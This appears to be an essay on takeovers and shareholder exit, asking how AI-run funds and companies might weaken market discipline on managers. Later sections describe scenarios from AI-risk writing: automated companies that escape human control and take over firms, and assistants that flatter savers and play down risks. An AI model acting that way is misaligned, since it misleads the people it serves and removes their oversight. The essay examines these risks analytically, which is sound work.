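Researchers had trouble finding Manne's effect in real takeovers. Most early studies found little or no link between a company's valuation and its chance of receiving a bid, and in one the targets were valued more highly than other companies. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, argue that two opposing effects hid the link. A low price attracts bidders, which they call the trigger effect. But investors who expect a bid buy the shares and raise the price before the bid arrives, which they call the anticipation effect.

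In the example, investors who see a 40% chance of a $100 offer and think the shares are otherwise worth $80 will pay up to $88. A researcher would then find a likely target whose price didn't look especially low. Expecting a bid can also prevent the bid, because at $88 it is no longer profitable. Edmans and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why waves of mergers die out, and why some chief executives say publicly that they fear a takeover, which can raise the share price and deter the bidder.

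Anticipation of a takeover also makes the share price a worse guide for directors. A badly run company's price may be fairly high because investors expect a new owner to replace the managers. Edmans told Knowledge at Wharton that boards are tempted to be lazy and just look at the share price.

To isolate the trigger effect, Edmans and colleagues first estimated what each company could be worth from the valuations of similar but more successful companies. The gap between that figure and the market price was the company's discount. They then needed something that lowered prices but was unrelated to the quality of management, and chose withdrawals from mutual funds. They calculated how much of each company the funds would have sold if they had met withdrawals by selling every holding in proportion. This kept the fund managers' opinions out of the measure. They also excluded funds that specialise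 in one industry, because savers might move money into or out of those when they expect takeovers.

In a simple comparison, companies at the 75th percentile of discounts were 1 percentage point more likely to receive a bid in the following year than companies at the 25th. When the researchers used withdrawals to isolate the trigger effect, the difference rose to 7 points. The average company's chance of a bid was about 6%, so a large discount would roughly double it.

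Later work casts serious doubt on the 7 points. Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, showed that the usual measure of pressure from withdrawals accidentally includes the company's own share return that quarter. Some companies that seem to be under pressure from withdrawals are therefore companies whose shares fell for other reasons, perhaps including bad management. Once Wardlaw removed this error, withdrawals barely lowered prices, and many published results that relied on the measure disappeared.

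*Selection Bias in Mutual Fund Fire Sales* (Berger, 2022) found a second flaw. The measure assumes that funds needing cash sell all their holdings in proportion, but they avoid selling poorly performing companies whose shares are hard to trade. In Berger's simulations, this doubled the size of the estimated effects. Neither criticism shows that bidders ignore low prices, and Manne's reasoning remains plausible, but 7 points is not a reliable estimate of how much a lower price raises the chance of a bid.

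### Hostile bids before modern share prices

Accurate prices matter most in a hostile takeover, one that the target's board opposes. A friendly bidder can inspect the target's private records, while a hostile bidder usually has to rely on public information, including the share price. In *Stock Market Prices and the Market for Corporate Control* (2016), Armour and Cheffins used a collection of American contests for control from 1900 to 1965 to examine whether hostile bids developed because prices became more accurate.

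An efficient price can mean one that reacts promptly to public information or one that is close to what the company is worth. Early twentieth-century prices reacted quickly to news, but they matched companies' worth less closely because companies published little information.

Raiders of that period who wanted a majority of a company's shares almost always bought them on the stock exchange. This can be ruinously expensive. If a raider buys half of a company's 100 million shares while the price climbs steadily from $80 to $130, she pays $105 on average and may never reach a majority. In the 1950s and 1960s, raiders switched to the cash tender offer, in which the bidder offers all shareholders a fixed price. Armour and Cheffins think the older method worked partly because raiders could disguise their buying with manipulative tricks that are no longer available. Investors also knew too little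 about companies to tell why a share was rising.

Contests became more common over the period, and more of the raiders had no previous connection with their targets. Better prices and fuller accounts probably helped these outsiders, but some raiders managed without accurate prices. In every part of the period, proxy contests, in which a challenger asks shareholders to vote out the board, outnumbered attempts to buy control, according to the two researchers' summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Price accuracy doesn't explain this pattern either, since proxy contests stayed popular even as prices became more accurate.

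### When a large shareholder leaves first

A large shareholder's sale can affect a takeover through more than the share price. In the model from *Large Shareholder Trading and Takeovers* (Gopalan, 2006), the sale also spreads the stake among many small investors, which makes the shares easier to trade and lets a bidder build her own stake more cheaply. A shareholder who wants new managers may therefore do better to sell part of his holding quietly than to ask publicly for a bid, which would raise the price. He might even sell shares he thinks are too cheap.

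Gopalan tested this on 706 big acquisitions by American companies with a large institutional shareholder, since managers who overpay for rivals often need discipline. If the largest institution sold more than half its stake in the following year, the company was 35% more likely than a similar one to be taken over in the next four years, so a 16% chance would become about 22%.

Two of the cases involved the fund company Fidelity. It was the largest shareholder in Nellcor, which announced a merger with Puritan-Bennett in 1995. Nellcor's shares did badly, Fidelity sold more than half its 12.4% stake within a year, and Mallinckrodt announced in 1997 that it was buying Nellcor. Fidelity was also the largest shareholder in St. Jude Medical, whose shares did even worse after it announced a merger in 1996. This time Fidelity slightly increased its stake, no takeover followed, and the chief executive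 was replaced in 1999. St. Jude was about five times as large as Nellcor, which would have made it harder to buy.

The sellers and bidders may simply have noticed the same declining companies. Gopalan found that sales still predicted takeovers after allowing for the fall in the share price, and that institutions sold more slowly as a takeover approached. The slowdown suggests they knew by then that a bid was likely, but it can't show that they intended to cause one when they started selling.

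A program that sold a 12% stake would lower the price and spread the shares among more owners in the same way. The bidder would still have to find out whether the company was badly run, so a person may examine the company at this point even though no one asked why the machines sold its shares.

### From the choice of target to the last share

A bid passes through several decisions, and only some of them concern the quality of the managers.

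| Step | Who decides | Does the decision depend on how well the managers perform? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | The bidder's executives and their bankers | Often, though a cheap price may be enough |
| Valuing it | The same people | Yes, if the plan is to run it better |
| Approving and financing the offer | The bidder's board and its lenders | Partly |
| Responding | The target's board | Yes, but the directors are judging people they appointed |
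| Buying after the announcement | Arbitrageurs | Hardly at all |
| Selling to the bidder | The target's shareholders | Partly, through what they think the shares are worth |

Software suits the first step well. The discount that Edmans and colleagues calculated can be used to screen for targets, because it compares each company's price with what similar companies achieve. A language model could then read the filings of the hundred companies with the largest discounts and look for wasteful acquisitions or unexplained resignations. Man Group's agents already do similar reading for portfolio managers. However, these are investors' tools, and none of the AI-run funds described earlier claims to look for companies to take over.

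A stock screen can show that a company is cheap without showing why. Manne noted that outsiders have to guess how well a company could be doing, while its managers know. A program trained on public documents has the same disadvantage as any other outsider.

To value the target, a hostile bidder needs to know what the company is worth now and what it would be worth under her control. She can take the first figure from the market. The second depends on her plans, such as which factories she would close, and on whether the engineers would stay. A model can quickly calculate the results of those plans, but the estimate has little margin for error. In the example, the bidder pays $104 a share, including costs, for shares she values at $110 each, so she loses money if her valuation is more than about 5.8% too high.

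### What directors cannot hand over

Delaware company law requires every director to be a natural person, and the board must approve a merger agreement before it goes to the shareholders. Directors may consult any program they like, but a program cannot vote for them.

Courts also expect directors to examine a sale before approving it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company, Trans Union, at a two-hour meeting without properly examining its value. Directors who accepted a program's valuation after a few minutes would be making a human decision only in form and would risk the same criticism. The statute protects directors who rely in good faith on their own staff and on carefully chosen experts, but it describes those experts as persons. A board therefore has more protection when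 a banker has checked and signed the program's valuation than when it relies on the program's output alone.

A target's board has more room to decide. Wachter explains in *Takeover Defense When Financial Markets Are (Only) Relatively Efficient* that Delaware law recognises an "intrinsic" value that can differ from the share price. Directors who want to reject a bid can therefore claim, sincerely or not, that the market has undervalued the company. Both boards in the table of examples could make this claim when turning down $100, but the well-run company's directors would be right to refuse and the badly run company's would be making an excuse. A valuation model wouldn't settle the matter, because directors who chose its assumptions could usually get the figure they wanted.

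The board's strongest defence is the poison pill, a plan that lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a set limit. Suppose a bidder owns 15 million of a company's 100 million shares when the pill takes effect, and the other holders each buy one new share for every share they own. The company then has 185 million shares, and the bidder's stake falls from 15% to about 8%. Few bidders would accept that loss, so in practice a bidder needs the board to withdraw the pill. If the board refuses, the bidder can ask shareholders to elect different directors.

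Other countries leave boards less power. *High Frequency Trading, Information, and Takeovers* (Humphery-Jenner, 2011) reports that Australia forbids anti-takeover provisions and bars directors from acting purely to frustrate a bid. This gives shareholders more say in the decision, though they may no longer be the people who owned the company when the bidder chose it as a target.

### Investors who buy after the announcement

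Fich, Lantushenko and Sialm show that target companies' shares rise by more than 20% on average when a deal becomes public. Many holders then sell immediately and avoid the risk that the deal fails. The buyers are often merger arbitrageurs, investors who bet that announced deals will go through.

Suppose the $100 offer lifts the shares from $80 to $97. An arbitrageur who buys at $97 gains $3 if the bid succeeds and loses $17 if it fails and the price falls back to $80. To profit on average, she needs the chance of success to be above 85%. To estimate that chance, she studies competition law, the bidder's loans and the board's defences. Whether the present managers are good matters to her only if it affects the outcome. This is a well-defined forecasting problem with a clear result within months, so it suits a machine better than judging a chief executive does.

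Arbitrageurs also help to decide the result they are betting on. Once they own the shares, they want the bid to succeed and will usually sell to the bidder. If they have bought 30% of the company, a bidder who needs a majority can usually get more than half of the required shares from them. Gao, Kolokolova and Mattes recall the controversy over hedge funds when the American company Kraft Foods bought the British chocolate maker Cadbury in 2010. *The Guardian* asked whether it was time to "prune" hedge funds to protect Britain's takeover system. Long-term holders had still made a choice by selling to the funds, but they may have been choosing a quick profit.

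Arbitrage can also mislead the bidder's own board. When a bidder pays with its own shares, arbitrageurs commonly buy the target's shares and short the bidder's to protect themselves against a fall in the bidder's share price. *Price Pressure Around Mergers*, a study on the website of the investment firm AQR, attributes a substantial part of the usual fall in such bidders' share prices to this short selling. A director who saw her company's shares drop might conclude that investors thought the deal foolish, when many of the sellers were only hedging and would have sold whatever they thought of it.

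The remaining shareholders face a problem that the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart described in 1980. A small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed and the new owner to make the shares worth $110 would rather keep hers than sell for $100. If everybody reasons this way, nobody sells and the bid fails. Bidders reduce the problem by making it less attractive to keep the shares, for example by planning a later merger that forces out anyone who didn't sell, at the same price.

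A person might accept the $100 without thinking this through, while a trading agent told to get the most for her shares might hold out. Thousands of agents using the same model could then all hold out, making a worthwhile takeover harder. This is only a possibility, and individuals' agent accounts still hold far too little to decide a bid. A simpler instruction, such as selling after a 20% gain, would have the opposite effect and lead agents to sell to arbitrageurs.

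### Algorithms before a bid

Humphery-Jenner looked for signs of fast trading in Australian shares before takeover bids between 1998 and 2008. Trading data don't show who made each trade, so he looked at the gaps between trades, compared the volume in each five-minute period with the normal volume for that time of day, and compared the number of buy orders with the number of sell orders. He took all three measures from at least 11 days before the period in which he tried to predict a bid.

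These patterns helped predict which companies would receive a bid and were related to how the shares moved when the bid was announced. Humphery-Jenner concludes that some informed trading takes place before the announcement. The traders might have had inside information or worked out for themselves that a company was a likely target. Either way, a person could have decided to trade and used an execution algorithm to hide the trading. The measures are weak evidence that machines choose targets, because they would also pick up people trading unusually often.

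Even with a statistical link, bids are hard to predict because they are rare. The sample had 1,014 company-days with a bid and about 1.26 million without one, or roughly one bid per 1,250 company-days. A signal that doubled the chance of a bid on a given day would still be wrong more than 600 times for every time it was right.

For the bidder, early trading is mainly a cost. In the $80 example, she can afford a rise of $4.80 before the offer if she has to pay 25% above the latest price. Programs that detect purchases by her, or by people who know her plans, could push the price up by that much in a few days. Humphery-Jenner's data can't show how often this happens, because they include only announced bids. If a bidder gave up before announcing because the price rose too soon, the target would look like a company that nobody had tried to buy.

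In *Institutional Trading Around M&A Announcements*, Fich and colleagues find that hedge funds as a group increase their holdings of future targets by 7.2% in the quarter before the announcement, while mutual funds cut theirs by 3.0%. The mutual funds therefore miss part of the premium. If they sold because the targets were badly managed, their selling may have helped bring about the bid, but other shareholders received that part of the premium, which gives funds a poor incentive to study companies and sell.

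### Whether machines have much left to weaken

Kang writes that hostile takeovers are rare even in the United States, mainly because of poison pills. In many other countries, most companies have a family or other controlling shareholder whose agreement an outsider would need to buy control. A sceptic could say that this check had almost disappeared before machines took over much of the trading. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of research on mergers, goes further and concludes that the market for corporate control produces no meaningful benefits.

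The available rates don't measure how rare hostile bids are, because they all include friendly deals, which are little evidence of whether a board could resist an unwelcome buyer. The studies also cover different groups of companies and count different events. Edmans and colleagues' figure of about 6% a year covers bids in general, while Gopalan gives an annual rate of only 1.3% for takeovers of American companies with a large institutional shareholder. In the Australian sample, 540 of 1,186 companies received at least one bid in eleven years, including bids for part of a company and bids that failed.

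Hostile bids could be rare even if the threat of them is strong, just as sales could be rare even if the threat of exit is strong. Lehn thought in 1999 that there was plenty of evidence that takeovers discipline managers. Targets of hostile bids tended to have low valuations and had often wasted spare cash on bad projects. But bids were common in the 1980s, and if they became rare because boards adopted poison pills, managers have less reason to fear them. We can't tell from the number of bids alone whether the threat is keeping managers disciplined or boards are blocking takeovers.

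Whether the threat of a takeover deters a bad manager depends heavily on the disputed estimate, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose losing her job would cost a chief executive $10 million, and running the company badly gains her $0.3 million a year. If the resulting low price raised her yearly chance of a takeover by 7 percentage points, her expected loss would be $0.7 million, enough to deter her. Halving the effect, as a crude allowance for Berger's criticism, would reduce the loss to $0.35 million, which would barely deter her. If the effect were 1 percentage point, the loss would be $0.1 million, less than she gains. Even these figures assume that every bid succeeds and costs her the full $10 million. In the United States, many executives have golden parachutes, large payments they receive if they leave after a takeover. Kang considers these useful because they make managers more willing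 to accept a bid, but they also reduce what a bad manager stands to lose.

The sceptic is therefore probably right that trading programs have not destroyed a strong check on American managers. They could still weaken the check that remains, since a bidder has to pay more when programs push up the price of a badly run company. The effect should be larger where the law limits takeover defences, as in Australia, because the outcome of a bid there depends more on the price and less on the board.

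Where boards can use a poison pill, a determined bidder has to win a shareholder vote to replace the directors. The outcome then depends on index funds, which can't sell their shares in a badly run company but can vote against its board. The funds' staff, or any program they let vote for them, may have more influence over a contested takeover than all the traders whose selling lowered the share price.

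## What owners could still do if AI ran both the funds and the companies

The law still requires people at some points in a takeover, such as the directors who must approve a merger. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people could keep powers like these but lose their influence, because machines would do all the surrounding work.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose through actions such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. These institutions also rely on human work and thought, which limits how far they can neglect people. For example, a government funded by oil has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on their taxes and so needs them to prosper.

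If AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes companies and governments to use it, and both safeguards weaken even if no AI system tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues list trading among the few decisions that people have already delegated to programs, and warn that financial markets might become too fast for people to take part in.

Their argument also applies to exit, though it was made about something else. Exit has relied on analysts who find out that a company pays its suppliers late, and on managers who have salaries and jobs to lose. The analyst wanted a bonus and the manager wanted to keep hers, and together they protected a teacher's pension without trying to. Programs could do both jobs without either motive, so this check would survive only if somebody designed it into them.

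Shareholders could lose this check without becoming poorer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative disempowerment in which people stay wealthy, perhaps because they own capital, but make fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions. They distinguish this from absolute disempowerment, in which people would struggle to afford even necessities. Under relative disempowerment, a saver's fund might grow every year while she had no way to influence any company in it.

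### Companies that need nothing from outside

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined how companies might escape human control. Managers adopt software that recommends business decisions, then let it manage their staff, and companies that don't do the same fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, until this "Production Web" needs nothing from companies outside it.

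Auditors learn little, because the companies leave few records that a person can follow. Directors can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up the land, water and air that people need to survive.

Critch describes overwhelmed directors in the story but says almost nothing about shareholders, and so doesn't explain why selling shares would fail. One reason could be that the companies pay for their own growth, as most listed British companies already do, so they don't need a high share price to raise money. Directors who don't understand what a company is doing also can't tell its shareholders much.

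Critch's main point is that competitive pressure drives the process whichever companies or programs carry out each step, so correcting one of them may not stop it. But selling shares acts on only one company at a time, so it works best when some companies behave better than others. Suppose an investor sells a retailer's shares because its software ignores the directors, and buys shares in a rival. If competition has led the rival to run its business the same way, she has punished one company for something its competitors do too.

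In a faster version of the story, an automated organisation makes a fortune in the stock market and buys controlling stakes in major property companies. The takeover bidder is then a machine, and a low share price would only make its purchases cheaper.

### What competition does not explain

Both works give plausible reasons why companies would hand decisions to AI, but they mostly assume that the owners would then lose control of what the AI achieves. An online reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes this. An investor could let AI manage her money unsupervised and still collect all the profit, so competition alone gives her no reason to let AI own the shares. If human labour lost its value and AI earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people.

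Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so the reply predicts that economic power will become highly concentrated. It includes one writer's guess that, if AI faithfully did what people wanted, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among a few people, or a catastrophe caused by AI that did not do what people wanted. The objection behind this guess is strong. Critch's companies follow opaque aims that nobody chose for the owners' benefit, and if their aims did serve the owners, the story would need another reason for shareholders to lose out.

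Kulveit and colleagues argue against relying on ownership by citing English landowners, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is weaker for someone who owns an index fund, because the fund buys shares in new companies once they join the index. The comparison would be stronger if the fastest-growing companies never sold shares to the public.

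Even if the reply is right about income, a shareholder can receive a dividend without knowing whether good management would have doubled it. Selling her shares can remain a check on management only if she can tell how well the company is run and her sale affects whoever runs it.

### When the chief executive is a program

Suppose a program runs the company in the earlier $100 million example. It draws no salary, so it loses no money from the fall in the share price that cost a human manager $0.5 million in pay.

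A program might also have less to gain from bad management. But *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a later version of the Production Web scenario in which software learned its aims by imitating business leaders, and those aims mix profit with size, market share and social status. Wanting size and status is a common reason executives overpay for a rival. The software would have copied those aims without the pay that helps to restrain executives.

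The directors could tell the program in charge of the company to raise the share price. It might then respond to selling more single-mindedly than any person would, but it would also have a stronger incentive to write reports that appeal to investors' programs instead of running the company better.

They could also replace the program when the price falls. This should be cheaper than dismissing a person, since software needs no severance payment. But the threat of dismissal deters a human manager because she wants to keep her job. Many AI safety researchers hope to avoid systems that try to keep themselves from being switched off, and the threat of replacement wouldn't deter a program that had no goal of staying in place. Selling could still help directors notice a bad program and choose a better one, but only after the damage that the threat of exit is supposed to prevent.

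### The powers people would keep

People could still intervene in several ways, at very different speeds.

| Power | Who can use it | How fast | How widely it acts | Can it single out a badly run company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing money from a fund | Its savers | Usually days, but often months for a hedge fund | Across everything the fund holds | No |
| Changing a fund's mandate | The firm that runs it, or a large client such as a pension scheme | Weeks or months | Across one fund | Yes, if somebody writes a suitable rule |
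| Switching off a program | The firm that uses it | Seconds | Across that program's orders | No |
| Halting the market | Exchanges and regulators | Seconds, if automatic | One share or the whole market | It can stop trading in the company's shares, but not because of bad management |

Withdrawing money is the only one of these options that an ordinary saver can use alone. Suppose a teacher has £20,000 in a fund that keeps 1% of its money in a supermarket chain she thinks is badly run. If she takes her money out and the fund sells in proportion, it sells £200 of the supermarket's shares and £19,800 of shares in other companies. Her withdrawal puts far more pressure on the fund than on the supermarket.

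That could still be useful if it made the fund choose a better AI system. But the teacher would first have to know that the current one overlooks bad management. Suppose that failing costs savers 1% a year, while luck typically moves the fund's yearly result by 5% in either direction compared with similar funds. By the same reasoning as for the trading agents, the loss would take 100 years to reach twice the typical effect of luck, which is much longer than her career.

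Withdrawals could even end human supervision of funds. If a supervised fund earned 7% a year and an unsupervised one earned 8%, £10,000 would grow to about £38,700 in the first and £46,600 in the second after 20 years. Savers would have a good reason to move to the unsupervised fund, even if they wished somebody still checked the machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition to make strict human oversight unaffordable. So far, though, European funds that say they use AI have not clearly earned more than other funds, which gives savers little reason to give up supervision.

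Owners can respond to a company's conduct more precisely by giving their fund a new mandate. A pension scheme could tell its fund to sell any company that takes more than 90 days to pay its suppliers. The trustees would make the judgment, and a program could apply it as a rule to thousands of companies. The rule would miss any misconduct the trustees hadn't thought of, and a company could comply by paying on day 89, but managers would know what to avoid.

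### Twenty minutes in May 2010

A person can make a decision and still lose control of how a program carries it out. On 6 May 2010, share prices had already fallen amid worries about Greece when Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund firm, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts. These are futures that follow the S&P 500 index, so a fund can sell them to offset losses on shares it keeps. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the firm and quotes the official report.

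According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have sold the contracts in one block, given the order to a broker or managed the sale manually, but chose an algorithm. It was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale took only 20 minutes. At 9% of volume, this means the market traded over 800,000 contracts in that time.

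At first, high-frequency traders and others bought the contracts. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that when trading volume rose, the program sent more sell orders. High volume did not reliably mean that investors wanted to buy. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 40,000, the program doubles its sales to 3,600, even though no new investors want to hold them.

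Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, found that two shortages of buyers followed, one in the E-Mini and the other in individual shares (*May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*). The main indices, already down by more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared.

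The order's size alone can't explain all of this, since its 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. Its speed and the state of the market mattered too. In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly blames an ill-timed trade rather than a fault in the whole system, and questions whether it was wise to execute such a large order with a "fire-and-forget algorithm".

People decided to sell under a human mandate, and a person also chose to let the program ignore the price. But the firm was selling to protect itself against a fall in the whole market, so the sale wasn't exit. If a company's shares fell by 15% that afternoon and recovered before the close, the fall gave no information about its managers and was unlikely to change their pay.

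Critch and Russell treat the crash as one for which nobody in particular was responsible. They say people were able to step in and reverse the damage, but warn that this may not always be possible. The speed of the recovery, though, suggests that people did their most useful work before the crash, when they designed an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange. It stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme share trades, but most of the recovery had happened by then.

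### Controls that cannot make a fund sell

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. Some brokers had let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. The rule requires brokers to check each order automatically before it reaches the exchange, and to block any that would exceed the client's credit limit or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The rule might not have stopped the 2010 sale, because the program split the sale into many small orders and the firm could afford the whole trade.

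European rules require a kill function, the power to cancel a program's unexecuted orders. Using this power soon after the selling began on 6 May would have stopped it, but somebody at the firm would have had to recognise the problem within minutes.

Trading halts are automatic, so nobody has to notice a problem first. Daly mentions a trial, in the months after the crash, of circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp move. Today, if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The combined fall in May 2010 would have been enough to trigger the 7% halt. Separate limits pause trading in a single share when its price moves too far too fast.

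These rules cover orders and prices, so a program can obey all of them while judging companies badly. For example, it could spend a month selling its stake in a well-run company at sensible prices, with no order too large and no price fall fast enough to cause a halt. It could also keep its shares in a badly run company for ten years without sending any orders to check.

If nobody sells when the managers waste money, exit has failed. A kill function can't fix that, because it lets a person cancel a sale but not order one. A trading halt can also delay a sale by a blockholder who has just discovered a fraud. It is reasonable to accept that delay to avoid another crash, but regulators shouldn't count these controls as evidence that people still judge the managers.

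### One company's shareholders

Suppose a company has the shareholders in the table. At first, its discretionary managers and individual investors decide for themselves when to sell. Unsupervised agents then take over half of those holdings. The company's insiders (its directors and executives) also make human decisions, but the table's count excludes them because they aren't an outside check on themselves.

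| Shareholder | Stake | Human decisions to sell, before | Human decisions to sell, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantitative funds | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Discretionary managers | 35% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Individuals | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Insiders | 5% | Not counted | Not counted |
| Total | 100% | 55% | 27.5% |

Outside shareholders whose sales are decided by people hold half as much of the company as before. Index funds can't sell in response to bad management, so a fairer comparison excludes them. Among the remaining outsiders, the portion of shares held by those whose sales are decided by people falls from 79% to 39%.

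The effect on the managers could be much smaller or larger than that. Suppose four of the discretionary fund managers are blockholders with 5% each, and agents take over two of those stakes. In Edmans and Manso's model, going from four informed blockholders to two reduces the share of the damage reflected in the price from four fifths to two thirds. That would still easily deter the manager in the $100 million example. But if her pay moved by only 0.4% of the change in value, the price would have to reflect 75% of the damage to deter her. Losing two of the four informed blockholders would then remove the deterrent, unless the agents learned about the damage too.

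The count changes less if the test is whether a human set the mandate. Before the agents arrive, a person sets the goal and limits for all 95% that outsiders hold. Afterwards, this is clearly true of only 67.5%. Whether the other 27.5% passes depends on whether a mandate still counts as human when somebody gave an agent a goal and could overrule it but never checks what it does. It probably should count for assigning blame after a loss, but such a mandate would do little to keep the agent's decisions close to what the investor wants.

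A list of shareholders doesn't show how much of the information in a share price came from people. If the agents read the same reporters and analysts as the discretionary managers they replaced, the price might contain as much human information as before. But if those managers had been paying for interviews with suppliers and the agents relied on public accounts, the price would lose the information from the interviews, however well the agents analysed the accounts. An agent could also pay a person to visit the suppliers. It would then sell without a human decision but with better human information than many fund managers have today.

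### Whether faithful AI would be a better judge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that not every decision handed to AI is a loss. People are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and AI that faithfully served them might decide better.

This objection is strong for exit. A fund firm can lose clients by admitting a mistake, but a program that worked directly for savers would have no clients to lose, so it could sell a badly run company's shares at once.

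Rival funds provide another defence. Suppose a rival fund discovers that a company is hiding a cash shortage, sells $50 million of borrowed shares and publishes the evidence. If the price falls by 30%, the fund makes $15 million before costs. The less of this research other funds do, the more there is left to find, whether people or programs run the companies.

But rivals help only if they notice different things. Suppose ten funds each have a 30% chance of spotting the shortage. If their chances are independent, at least one fund will spot it 97% of the time. If all ten rely on the same model and data, and so succeed or fail together, the chance is still 30%. With three independent models shared among them, it is 66%. Models have traded differently under identical instructions, but they have also recommended similar shares, so the number of funds is a poor guide to how many independent judgments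 they make. Programs that spot the problem might also trade on it less aggressively if they had learned not to compete.

### Savers who ask a machine whether to leave

A saver's power to leave a fund is less useful if she depends on AI to tell her when to use it. Suppose she asks an AI assistant whether her fund's AI is any good, and the same company supplies both. The assistant might be honest, but she would have no independent way to find out. If it wrongly reassured her, she would keep her money in the fund, and there would be no withdrawal to signal a problem.

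When savers rely on the same assistant, too many of them can also withdraw their money. If the owners of 30% of a £10 billion fund follow its advice to leave, the fund has to sell £3 billion of shares in good and bad companies alike.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that faithful AI would warn people before they lose control, but it also makes the strongest case it can for the opposite view. In that scenario, people come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some people still choose truthful assistants, but others deny that these are any more truthful. Careful investors keep some control through the stock market for a while, but they have to rely on imperfect AI to keep up, and their share of the economy shrinks. The paper presents this scenario as coherent but less convincing than the danger of AI that seeks power.

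The reply also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, which is fair provided that somebody measures the problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much AI spends without supervision. European trade reports already contain some of this information for investment funds.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest laws that require human oversight or limit AI's ownership of assets and its part in markets. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would gain by avoiding them and countries that adopted them alone might fall behind. They also propose AI delegates that faithfully represent people and can keep up with other machines. Their critic wants something similar, so the two sides disagree less about the remedy than about how likely people are to get it.

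### Checking a fund without understanding its AI

A saver may never be able to check how a fund's AI reaches its decisions, but she could still learn something from what it sold and when. That would be much quicker than waiting 100 years for enough returns to judge it by.

Suppose researchers list companies that later had to admit to overpaying for a rival or hiding a cash shortage, and a fund owned 20 of them a year before the news. The fund normally sells a third of its holdings in a year, so it would have sold about seven of the 20 by chance. If it sold 12, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a fund with a one-in-three chance of selling each company would sell 12 or more only about 1.3% of the time.

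The researchers would have to choose the companies without knowing what the fund had sold, and allow for the possibility that it sold only after the price had begun to fall. The list would also need to include several kinds of frauds and blunders, because a program might detect excessive debt well but miss everything else. Large investment managers in the United States already publish most of their American shareholdings every quarter, so outsiders could run a rough version of this test without the funds' permission. It would work for a fund that holds shares for years, but not for one that buys and sells within the same quarter, because those trades would not appear in the reports.
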